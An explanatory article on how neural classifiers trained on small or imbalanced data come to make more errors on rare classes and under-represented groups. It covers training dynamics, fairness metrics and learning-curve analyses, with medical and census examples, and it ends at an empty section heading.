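# Bias in neural classifiers trained on small and imbalanced data, and its effects in healthcare and law

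## How a neural classifier learns, and what small and imbalanced data mean

A neural classifier is a computer program that learns to sort cases into categories from examples that are already labelled. Hospitals use such programs to look for disease in scans, and police forces use them to match faces. Some courts consult statistical scores, not all of them neural, that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A neural classifier contains many adjustable numbers, which are set by training on the examples, without anyone writing rules about tumours or faces. It tends to be wrong more often about outcomes or groups of people with few examples.

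### From an input to a decision

The input reaches the network as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels becomes 30,000 of them, as Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, works out: one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The simplest possible network, a single artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

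This raw score z can take any value. The sigmoid function then squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw score of 0 gives p = 0.5, a large positive score gives p near 1, and a large negative score gives p near 0. Users read p as the probability that, for example, the patient is ill.

A single neuron can only draw a straight boundary between two categories. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, gives an example where this fails because the points of one category form a disk and the points of the other form a ring around it. A single trained neuron classified 50% of the points correctly, no better than chance. A network with a "hidden layer" of four extra neurons between input and output classified all of them correctly. The hidden layer converts the inputs into new quantities, and a straight boundary in those quantities can separate the categories.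 *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) describes such a network as essentially logistic regression (the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes) on features that the hidden layers have learned. Large image classifiers have many more layers, but for a yes-or-no question their last step can also be logistic regression.

To turn a probability into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. Many programs use 0.5 by default, but a sensible value depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The usual recommended threshold for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced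 operations for every one on a patient who has cancer.

### How training works

Training needs a measure of how wrong the outputs are, which practitioners call the loss. For yes-or-no questions the common choice is cross-entropy. If the patient is ill, the penalty is −log p; if the patient is healthy, it is −log(1 − p). An ill patient with p = 0.9 costs 0.11, and an ill patient with p = 0.1 costs 2.30. The training loss is the average over all n examples, where y is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one:

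L = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

The weights start at small random values. The computer then works out the gradient, a list of slopes that gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w → w − ε · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate ε sets the size of the step. Hanada compares the procedure to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. In practice, each step computes the slopes on a small random sample of the examples, called a mini-batch, because using the whole dataset every time would be slow.

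For a single example, the slope of the loss with respect to the raw score is p − y, the prediction error. The slope is therefore nine times as steep for an ill patient with p = 0.1 as for an ill patient with p = 0.9. But the loss is an average that weights every patient equally. If 5% of patients are ill, a network can lower the loss from 0.69 to 0.20 by giving everyone p = 0.05 instead of p = 0.5, without distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones.

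### Small data, class imbalance and group imbalance

A dataset is small when it holds too few examples in total for its task. There is no fixed cut-off, but *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (Zhao, Gui and colleagues, 2025) defines a small dataset as one with far fewer examples than is normal for the application. A network trained on so few examples may overfit, which means it fits the training examples, including their accidental details, and does badly on new ones. Developers check for this by testing the network on examples held back from training. Birchfield, for example, trained an image network on 12 noisy pictures of plus signs and circles. It reached 100% accuracy on those 12 and 72.7% on 150 held-back pictures. The loss on the held-back pictures fell until pass 277 of 400 through the training data and then rose, while the loss on the training pictures kept falling.

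Class imbalance means unequal numbers of examples per label. It is usually measured by the imbalance ratio, the number of examples in the common class divided by the number in the rare class. If a disease is present in 2% of scans, the imbalance ratio is 49. In another of Birchfield's experiments, a network learned to classify photographs of cats, dogs, automobiles and trucks. The training set had 400 photographs of each class except trucks, which had 90. On a test set with 150 of each, the network recognised 134 automobiles and 13 trucks, and labelled 103 of the trucks as automobiles.

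Birchfield attributes this to class imbalance, which is probably the main cause, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. Trucks had fewer examples than the other classes, but they also had few in absolute terms, and they look like automobiles. Resemblance matters even when classes are the same size, as the same network often confused cats with dogs despite having 400 examples of each. Zhao and colleagues write that a model can do well on imbalanced data when the classes are clearly distinct, and that overlap between them makes errors worse. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, treat the imbalance ratio, the number of examples per input feature and the separation between classes as distinct sources of difficulty. They started from a balanced genomic dataset and changed only the ratio. The share of rare cases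 that their classifiers caught collapsed once the ratio passed a point that depended on the other two quantities.

Group imbalance means that the data contain more examples from some groups of people than from others, regardless of the examples' labels. Hanada noticed that automatic subtitles once worked poorly for his Japanese accent but well for a colleague's Indian accent. He suggests that either his accent was too strong or the training data were skewed. The anecdote can't establish which explanation is right, but it illustrates how under-representation can affect a member of a group, even when no word or label is rare.

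Any of these conditions can occur without the others. A dataset of a million scans that includes 20,000 cases of a disease is large but imbalanced by class. A dataset of forty scans, half from ill patients and half from women, is small but may be perfectly balanced. In a dataset with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, nine-tenths of the patients can still come from one ethnic group.

When a disease is rare and a patient group is small, their shares of the data multiply. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 scans, 2% of them show the disease, and the group makes up a tenth of the patients. If the disease is equally common in every group, the network has 200 examples of it to learn from, 20 of them from that group. With 1,000 scans, it has 20 examples, two of them from that group. The imbalance ratio is 49 in both datasets, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to how many examples the network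 has.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish class imbalance from group imbalance, which they call "attribute imbalance", and find both in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. They divided its 167,093 training images by patient group and by whether the image showed any disease. The largest resulting subset had 51,606 images (30.9%), and the smallest had 506 (0.3%).

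### Measuring performance: 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients take a test and 50 of them are ill. A model that labels every patient healthy is right about 950 of them, so its accuracy is 95%, but it misses all 50 ill patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that such a model's accuracy rises as the disease becomes rarer.

Better measures use four counts. True positives (TP) are ill patients the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are ill patients it misses. False positives (FP) are healthy patients it flags, and true negatives (TN) are healthy patients it does not flag. We can compare the do-nothing model with a classifier that correctly flags 40 of the 50 ill patients and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 healthy ones.

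| Measure | Formula | Calls everyone healthy | Catches 40 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 95% | 89.5% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0% | 10% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 30% |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + 1 − false positive rate) / 2 | 50% | 85% |

The useful classifier has the lower accuracy of the two but the higher balanced accuracy, because balanced accuracy gives the ill and the healthy equal weight as groups, however few people are ill. It also weights the two kinds of error equally, although in medicine they are rarely equally serious.

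Precision also depends on the proportion of patients who are ill. Sensitivity is calculated only from ill patients and the false positive rate only from healthy ones, so neither changes if only that proportion changes, as van Amsterdam (2024) explains in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. In a study of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX at the 10% threshold caught 414 of the malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 164 of the 460 benign ones, giving a sensitivity of 95%, a false positive rate of 36% and a precision of 72%. If the same sensitivity and false positive rate held in a clinic where only 5% of tumours were malignant, precision would drop to about 12%.

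All these figures depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 means the classifier ranks patients no better than random guessing, and 1 means it ranks every ill patient above every healthy one.

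AUROC depends only on the ranking, so dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though no patient would then reach a 10% threshold. Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, one in ten should turn out to be ill. ADNEX ranked the 894 women well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more of them had cancer than its probabilities implied.

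### The same patients in two groups

Suppose the 1,000 patients include 900 in group A and 100 in group B, with the disease equally common in both. This example uses the classifier that detects 40 of the 50 cases.

| | All | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Ill | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Ill and caught | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Healthy but flagged | 95 | 85 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 89.9% | 86.0% |
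| Sensitivity | 80% | 87% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10.0% | 9.9% | 10.5% |
| Precision | 30% | 31% | 9% |
| Share flagged | 13.5% | 13.8% | 11.0% |

The overall sensitivity of 80% is fairly close to group A's sensitivity but far above group B's. The group gap, or difference in sensitivity between the two groups, is 67 percentage points, and the worst-group performance is group B's 20%. Comparing accuracy by group would hardly have revealed this gap, because healthy patients make up most of both groups and so largely determine accuracy. Group B has only five ill patients, so detecting one more would double its sensitivity, and a real audit would have to report a confidence interval for that figure.

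Whether the classifier is fair depends on what ought to be equal. de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in machine learning*, sort the many published criteria for groups under three main principles:

- Equal rates of positive predictions ("independence"): P(flagged | group) is the same for every group.
- Equal error rates ("separation"): P(flagged | ill, group) and P(flagged | healthy, group) are the same for every group, so sensitivity and the false positive rate match.
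- Equal calibration ("sufficiency"): P(ill | score, group) is the same for every group, so a given score means the same risk for everyone. For a yes-or-no output, this includes equal precision.

The classifier in the example comes close to equal rates of positive predictions, flagging 14% of group A and 11% of group B. But its error rates differ greatly between the groups, and a flagged person has a 31% chance of being ill in one group and 9% in the other. For a diagnosis, equal rates of positive predictions are a weak test of fairness, and a misleading one if the disease is more common in one group. In a bail decision, the false positive rate clearly matters, because a false positive can mean jail for someone who would not have reoffended. When the outcome is more common in one group, it is generally impossible to satisfy every criterion at once. This conflict became widely known through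 scores used to predict reoffending.

### What "bias" means

Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, analysed 6,520 papers and found no shared meaning for "bias". Some researchers use the word for the constant b in the neuron's formula, a number to tune. Others use it in a statistical sense, for error that leans in one direction and does not average out, as when a scale always reads a kilogram too heavy. It can also mean skewed training data or, in the social sense, unfair treatment of a group of people. In everyday speech it usually suggests a prejudiced person.

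From here on, bias means that a classifier systematically errs more often on one class or group of people than on another. This is close to the statistical sense, with errors counted separately for each class and group. The term doesn't imply that the developers are prejudiced, and a large gap between groups can arise without anyone intending it. Whether a gap is also unjust depends on how the errors affect people, which is why Jarrahi and colleagues argue against treating bias as a purely technical problem.

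## How rare classes lose out during training

Training adjusts a network's weights over many small steps, and the network's errors on a rare class change during this process. In many experiments, the network first labels every case as the common class. Later it classifies all the rare training examples correctly but still misses new cases of the rare class.

### Before training

Before training, a network with random weights often splits cases unevenly between two classes. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024) passed photographs of dogs and cats through small untrained networks of two designs, using many different random starts. Networks of the first design usually labelled about half the photographs "dog", while those of the second most often labelled either all of them "dog" or none.

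The designs differed in two ordinary components, the activation function and the pooling rule. The activation function is a fixed curve that each neuron applies to its weighted sum, and the pooling rule merges neighbouring values in an image into one. The first design used an S-shaped curve and averaged the neighbours, while the second replaced negative values with zero and kept only the largest neighbour.

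Such a network has one output per class, and the larger output determines the label. Across a dataset, each output varies around its own average, which depends on the random weights. If the two averages are far apart compared with this variation, the network gives almost every picture the same label. Adding layers can amplify this bias but does not create it, and how developers rescale the input data also affects it.

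A strong initial bias limits accuracy until training removes it. On balanced two-class data, a network that assigns 90% of cases to one class can classify at most 60% of all cases correctly. In experiments by Francazi and colleagues, training took longer to remove stronger biases. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) report in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* that the choice of loss function also matters, as two losses designed to tolerate mislabelled examples could fail to correct a strong initial bias.

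The class this bias favours depends on the random weights, so the bias doesn't consistently work against the rare class. Francazi and colleagues suggest that it might even help on imbalanced data. The consistent disadvantage for rare classes comes from training.

### The first steps

A network can lower its loss by matching the overall frequency of each label, without telling cases apart. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks' outputs early in training match these frequencies and ignore the input. The paper proves this for simplified networks without activation functions and reports the same behavior in image networks. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, a network at this stage never predicts the rare class.

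To explain why the rare class suffers at this stage, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, split the loss into one part for each class:

L = L_common + L_rare

Each part has its own gradient, and a training step follows the sum of the two. For a small step of size ε, the rare class's loss changes by approximately

ΔL_rare ≈ −ε · |g_rare|² · (1 + C cos α)

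Here |g_rare| is the size of the rare class's gradient, and C is the size of the common class's gradient divided by it. The angle between the two gradients is α. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The rare class's loss therefore falls only if

1 + C cos α > 0

C starts near the imbalance ratio because each class's gradient is the sum of the gradients from its examples, and at a random start a typical example contributes about equally in either class. A class with sixty times as many examples therefore starts with a gradient roughly sixty times as large.

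If the gradients are 120° apart, cos α = −0.5. With balanced classes, C = 1 and the expression equals 0.5, so both classes' losses fall. With C = 60, it equals 1 − 30 = −29, so the same step raises the rare class's loss. For the common class, the ratio is 1/60 and the expression is about 0.99, so its loss still falls. The condition fails at any angle above about 91° when C = 60, but only for exactly opposed gradients when C = 1.

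Part of the conflict comes from the constant b in the neuron's formula. Each example adds its prediction error, p − y, to the slope for b. At p = 0.5, sixty healthy patients each contribute +0.5, and one ill patient contributes −0.5. Training therefore lowers b, which lowers every patient's predicted probability of illness. If b were the only adjustable number, it would settle where p = 1/61, because the healthy patients' sixty contributions of 1/61 would then cancel the ill patient's −60/61.

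By that point the two classes have equal influence on b, even though the imbalance ratio is still 60. Francazi and colleagues find a similar pattern in whole networks, where C roughly follows the imbalance ratio at the start of training but not later, because examples the network already classifies well contribute little to the gradient. The network can't improve on the rare class until the common class's gradient has shrunk.

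### A 60:1 experiment

Francazi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They trained a network on 30,000 pictures of animals and 500 of vehicles. Within the first pass through the data, its accuracy rose to 100% on animals and fell to zero on vehicles. They call this fall the "minority initial drop".

They then changed the training rule to scale the two classes' gradients to equal size before adding them, and the drop disappeared. Within about 200 passes, the network had beaten the best result that ordinary training reached in 3,500. On a test set with 600 pictures of each class, average sensitivity across the two classes peaked at 87.6% with the new rule and 73.3% with the ordinary one. Reaching 70% took 122 steps with the new rule and about 2,200 with the ordinary one.

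Both versions used every training picture at every step. Most training uses small random batches, which also make the gradient for the rare class less reliable. At a ratio of 60:1, a batch of 122 pictures contains two vehicles on average, and their gradient is a poor estimate of the gradient from all 500. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so if the gradients from individual pictures vary equally in both classes, the error is about √60, or nearly eight, times as large for vehicles as for animals.

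Scaling the gradients to equal size cannot fix this, because the rare class's gradient still points in the wrong direction. In a test on trucks and cars with a 7:1 imbalance, the drop returned when Francazi and colleagues combined the scaling rule with small batches. It disappeared when they also used a form of resampling that put equal numbers of each class in every batch.

How long this phase lasts also depends on the optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into changes to the weights. In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) analysed idealised optimizers on data containing a small part not labelled as different. They derived bounds, valid for any such part, on how long training continues to favour the majority. The bounds depend on ψ, which measures the small part's influence on the loss. The bound grows as 1/ψ² for plain gradient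 descent and as 1/ψ for sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. Cutting ψ to a tenth therefore multiplies the first bound by 100 and the second by 10. These bounds do not prove that sign descent is faster on every problem.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They removed many of the car pictures from CIFAR-10 and compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with two optimizers that rescale the gradient, AdamW and Muon. Over the first 30 iterations, average accuracy on cars was 86.0% with SGD, 91.8% with AdamW and 96.5% with Muon. After iteration 40, accuracy reached 99% on both cars and the other pictures, so in this test the optimizer mainly affected the speed of learning. The difference lasted longer in a small language model. With SGD, the loss on the rarest 5% of tokens (words or pieces of words) rose throughout the experiment, but with AdamW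 and Muon it rose at first and then fell.

### Late training

A network trained for long enough can usually fit even its rare examples. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tracked this process on 30 two-class datasets with imbalance ratios from about 2 to 129. The datasets were tables of measurements on subjects ranging from wine quality to mammography. The researchers trained a small network on 80% of each dataset for at least 250 passes and tested it on the rest. On three balanced datasets of iris flowers, used for comparison, the networks learned both classes at about the same pace and reached 100% training accuracy within 20 passes.

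On the imbalanced datasets, accuracy on the common class reached at least 99% within three passes through the training data. On most of them, training accuracy on the rare class fell to 0% before it began to rise. It eventually reached 100%, but test accuracy was generally lower on the rare class than on the common one. The gap tended to be larger at higher imbalance ratios. Mustapha and colleagues conclude that the networks had overfitted the rare examples.

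Two datasets were exceptions. A dataset of computer-network attacks had a ratio of about 100, yet the neural network learned both classes equally quickly and did well on new cases. The two classes barely overlap, with a silhouette coefficient of 0.91. This coefficient measures separation on a scale from −1 to 1, and most of the other datasets scored below 0.2. A protein dataset had an even higher ratio, 111, but included about 1,300 rare cases. Its neural network avoided the early fall to zero, although it learned the rare class more slowly.

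Two of the datasets, one of mammography data and one of bacterial protein measurements, are similar enough for a rough comparison. Both have imbalance ratios of around 40 and silhouette coefficients of about 0.45, but the mammography dataset has roughly 260 rare cases and the protein dataset has seven. Training accuracy for the rare class fell to zero only on the protein dataset.

The datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot prove that the number of rare cases made the difference. Some of the test results also rest on very few cases. The bacterial dataset has only seven rare cases, and the fifth used for testing amounts to one or two, so a single case could move sensitivity by 50 or 100 percentage points. The evidence for the early fall is stronger, because the same pattern appeared in most of the datasets.

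### When rare classes merge

The networks in that study had only two classes, but a network with several rare classes can also lose the ability to tell the rare ones apart. Its last layer has a separate list of weights for each class, which it multiplies by the features from the earlier layers. Each list can be drawn as an arrow, and if the arrows are equally long, the class whose arrow points closest to the direction of the features gets the highest score. With ten balanced classes, long training tends to spread the arrows evenly, with about 96° between every pair, the widest equal spacing possible.

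Imbalance disturbs this arrangement. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) found that the arrows of the rare classes draw closer together as the imbalance ratio grows and coincide once it passes a certain value, an effect they named "minority collapse". The network then gives all the rare classes equal probabilities, whatever the input. If the rare classes were three skin diseases, the network might still distinguish them from common moles, but it could only guess which of the three a patient had.

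Fang and colleagues predicted this from a simplified model that keeps only the last layer of the network. It treats the features of each training example as numbers that training can set freely. Limits on the average size of the weights and features stand in for weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The common classes make up most of the average loss, so under these limits the lowest loss comes from separating them well and letting the rare classes merge. The model leaves out the inputs, so it can't represent similarities between classes. It also describes the end point with the lowest loss but doesn't show whether training reaches it. The proof covers only the limit as the ratio goes to infinity, and the finite threshold comes from numerical solutions and experiments.

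Fang and colleagues trained image networks on two ten-class datasets after removing most of the pictures from three, five or seven of the classes. In every combination, the rare classes merged once the ratio of pictures per common class to pictures per rare class was high enough. Stronger weight decay caused the collapse at a lower ratio in the networks they compared. Some of the ratios were extreme, and one network with seven common classes collapsed completely on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 5,000, when each rare class had a single picture. Poor performance on a class with one training picture is hardly surprising, whatever the ratio.

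Collapse also differs from the overfitting that Mustapha and colleagues describe. Their networks reached 100% training accuracy on the rare class, but a collapsed network cannot do so on every rare class because it gives several of them equal probabilities.

In *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, Hong and Ling (2023) later derived the exact imbalance ratio at which collapse begins in a closely related model. They also found that the effect of imbalance fades as the number of examples grows, even if the ratio stays the same. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) reports a similar collapse in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to examples of the same class.

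It is less clear how well these results describe the training of real networks. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) criticises earlier theoretical work on weight decay for analysing the ideal solutions of oversimplified models and ignoring how optimizers behave. A developer therefore can't use the theory to choose a safe imbalance ratio for a particular network.

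### Is imbalance itself the problem?

On one view, classifiers do badly on rare classes because there are too few rare cases, the classes overlap and the threshold is badly chosen, not because of the unequal numbers themselves. Mustapha and colleagues cite earlier studies that offer versions of all three explanations.

The case for the threshold is easiest to see in a classifier that has nothing left to learn. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué analyse two classes whose measurements follow bell curves of the same shape, with centres a distance d apart, measured in standard deviations. They use a reduced distance when there are few examples per input feature, but the calculation here assumes that the classifier knows both curves exactly. If it makes as few errors as possible overall, the share of rare cases that it misses is

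Φ(−d/2 + ln(r)/d)

where r is the imbalance ratio and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table gives the results for three distances.

| Distance between classes (d) | Rare cases missed at 1:1 | Rare cases missed at 60:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 85% |
| 4 | 2% | 16% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 1% |

When d = 2, this classifier misses 85% of rare cases, even though it has enough data and no flaw in its training. The misses come entirely from the overlap between the classes and the placement of the threshold. Common cases outnumber rare ones sixty to one, so flagging doubtful cases would add more errors than it prevented. A threshold that gives the two classes equal weight would reduce the missed share to 16%, but it would also wrongly flag 16% of the common class.

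Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué also write that the overall error rate rises with imbalance, but by their formula it falls. When d = 2, it drops from 16% at 1:1 to 1.5% at 60:1, because there are so few rare cases to miss.

The other evidence for this view comes from real and simplified networks. In the experiments by Mustapha and colleagues, a high imbalance ratio did little damage when the classes were well separated, and having many rare cases prevented the early fall to zero. Hong and Ling also found that imbalance matters less as the dataset grows.

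In some experiments, results differed even though the number of rare examples and the overlap between classes stayed the same, so neither can account for the differences. Fang and colleagues gave each rare class five or six training pictures and varied only the number of pictures in the common classes. Accuracy on the rare classes was worse at a common-to-rare ratio of 1,000 than with balanced data. In one test at that ratio, repeating the rare pictures during training raised accuracy on them from 20% to 57%. Francazi and colleagues likewise improved results in their 60:1 experiment by changing only the training rule.

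The threshold might account for some of these poor results. Both groups assigned each case to the class with the highest score, and a network trained on imbalanced data tends to give rare classes low scores. Some of the networks that did badly may have ranked the cases well and needed only a different threshold. But changing the threshold cannot help a network that gives every patient the same probability, as happens early in training, or separate rare classes that have merged.

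Imbalance is therefore most likely to be harmless in a two-class problem with plenty of rare cases, long training and a carefully chosen threshold. The risk is greatest when developers stop training early or train a network to distinguish several rare classes. Francazi and colleagues attribute the damage early in training to the difference in size between the classes' gradients. Imbalance is only one possible cause of that difference, so the same damage could occur in a balanced dataset if one class is much harder to learn than another.

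## Why few examples of a group mean more errors for it

A classifier often makes more errors on groups with few training examples, partly because a pattern learned from 100 people is less reliable than one learned from 10,000. But other factors also affect accuracy, and some large groups get worse predictions than small ones.

### Noise, model bias and variance

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a group's error into three parts. They imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same population and training one model on each. The main prediction for a patient is the majority vote of these models.

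- Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make, because the available measurements don't settle the outcome. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes.
- Model bias is the error that arises when the main prediction differs from the best possible one, usually because the model is too simple for the pattern. Statisticians just call it "bias", but it is narrower than a classifier's tendency to err more on one group.
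- Variance is the error that arises when individual models depart from the main prediction because each learned from a different sample.

A group's expected error is the sum of the three, and the group gap is the difference between two such sums:

error = N + M + V

gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (M_A − M_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

Suppose that 20% of patients with a certain record die. The best rule predicts survival for all of them and is wrong 20% of the time. If 90 of 100 trained models also predict survival and the other ten predict death, model bias is zero and variance is 10%. The expected error is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. This is less than the 30% we would get by adding the best rule's error to the variance, because the ten models that predict death are right about the patients who die. For yes-or-no predictions, the exact theorem weights the terms to correct for this.

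Each term has its own remedy.

| Term | Why it may be higher for one group | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The measurements predict the outcome less well | New measurements |
| Model bias | The model is too simple for that group's pattern | A more flexible model |
| Variance | The group has few examples, or its members differ more | More examples from the group |

The remedies can conflict, because a more flexible model often has higher variance, which increases the error for a group with few examples. Differences between groups in variance and noise can also cancel out, so a small group with high variance and low noise may have the same error as a large group with low variance and high noise.

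Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, even the best possible classifier has different error rates for them. Developers can then close the gap only by adding information or by accepting worse predictions than the data allow, for instance by levelling down (raising the error rate of the group with fewer errors).

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how error falls as the training set grows. Chen and colleagues assume that with enough data each group's curve follows

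error = a × n^(−b) + d

where n is the number of training examples from the group. The first part shrinks as n grows, and b sets the speed. The constant d is the error that would remain with unlimited data, made up of noise and any model bias that more examples cannot remove. Earlier studies that they cite found curves of this shape for deep neural networks as well as for simpler models.

If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the first part is 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The table gives the total error for two values of d.

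| Examples from the group | Error if d = 5% | Error if d = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 20% |
| 1,600 | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1% | 10.1% |

If d, the error that remains however many examples are added, is 5% for both groups, a group with 10,000 examples has an error of 6% and a group with 100 has an error of 15%. Adding 1,500 examples from the smaller group would cut the gap from 9 percentage points to 1.5. But if d is 10% for the smaller group, its error can never fall below 10%, so it will stay at least 4 points above the larger group's 6%.

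The larger group can also have the higher d. If it has 10,000 examples and a d of 10%, its error is 11%, while a group with 1,600 examples and a d of 5% has an error of 7.5%.

Developers can estimate what more data would achieve by training on subsets of different sizes, fitting the curve and extending it. The estimate of d is often poor because the first part dominates at practical sample sizes. Developers also can't tell from a high d whether the problem is model bias or noise, so they may not know whether to change the model or take new measurements.

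*Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) proves upper limits on a group's error in an idealised setting. These limits rise as the expected number of training examples from the group falls. A small group could therefore have more errors, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

### Intensive care, incomes and book reviews

Chen and colleagues applied their method to 25,879 adult intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They used logistic regression, not a neural network, to predict deaths in hospital from the words in the first 48 hours of clinical notes. The model ranked patients fairly well overall, with an AUROC of 0.81. The last column of the table shows its error rates for cancer patients, for whom the differences between groups were especially large.

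| Self-reported group | Patients | Died in hospital | Error rate for cancer patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,377 | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| Other | 3,761 | 18.4% | 30.2% |
| Black | 2,327 | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| Hispanic | 832 | 10.3% | 12.3% |
| Asian | 583 | 14.2% | 21.6% |

White patients made up 71% of the dataset, but error across all patients was lowest for the Hispanic group and highest for "Other". Death rates may explain part of this difference, because they were also lowest in the first group and highest in the second. They cannot explain why error rates differed so much between Hispanic and Black patients, who died at similar rates.

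Larger training sets narrowed some of the gaps. For cancer patients, however, the researchers estimated that more notes of the same kind would not help, and they recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories. The figures for the smallest groups are uncertain, since a test set with a fifth of the Hispanic patients would include only about 17 deaths.

In a second test, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. It missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. This gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but the fitted curves implied that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Among managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may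 explain pay better for male managers than for female managers, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

Variance appeared to matter most in a third test, which predicted star ratings from the text of book reviews. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the error was higher for those reviews. The fitted values of d were almost identical for the two groups, so noise was unlikely to explain the difference. When the researchers added only reviews of women's books to the training data, the error for those books fell well below the error for men's.

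### When one group's data helps another

The learning curve above counts only a group's own examples, although developers usually train one model on everyone. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for the whole dataset:

error = σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

In this formula, n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the number from all groups, and δ corresponds to d. σ² and τ² determine how much n_g and n each matter. If developers train a separate model for each group, τ is zero.

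Suppose σ², τ², p and q are all 0.5, and δ is 5%. A group with 100 of the 10,000 training examples then has an error of 10.5%. Adding 10,000 examples from other groups lowers this error by about 0.15 percentage points. Adding just 100 examples from the group itself lowers it about ten times as much, by 1.5 points.

How much other groups' data helps depends on how similar the groups are. Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Bias-inducing geometries* with a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The model has two groups, each a cloud of points with one dimension per measurement. Each group has its own straight boundary that determines the true labels, and a single artificial neuron learns from both groups' data combined. In their example, the groups are the men and women in a drug trial, and the label records whether the drug works for a person.

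The neuron's accuracy can differ between groups for several reasons besides their sizes. One is how much a group's members vary, because a more varied group needs more examples. When the groups had equal numbers of examples but one varied more, the neuron's accuracy on them differed. In some cases, the neuron was more accurate on a less varied group with only 10% of the examples than on the majority.

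Another reason is that the groups may need different boundaries. A single neuron has only one boundary, which has to be a compromise, and the larger group influences it more. But a gap in error rates can appear even when both groups share the same true boundary and the neuron could in principle classify everyone correctly. This happened when one group was small and group membership was correlated with the label, and the effect was stronger when data were scarce. How often each label occurs within a group also matters.

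Sarao Mannelli and colleagues then compared training on both groups together with training on each separately. The smaller group again made up 10% of the data. Joint training improved accuracy for the smaller group if the two groups' boundaries were similar enough and the dataset was not too small. The larger group also gained at intermediate dataset sizes, but not when data was abundant. On very small datasets the neuron overfitted, and accuracy dropped more for the smaller group than for the larger one.

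Training a separate model for each group therefore often makes predictions worse for the smaller group, even though it may seem fairer. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that separate classifiers raised the error rates of both groups.

The solution relies on a method from statistical physics that has not been rigorously proved for this model, though simulations matched its predictions. A single neuron is also much simpler than a modern image network, and real data contain correlations that the model leaves out. When the researchers varied the groups' shares in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, accuracy was again higher for whichever group was much larger.

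### Adding only cats or only dogs

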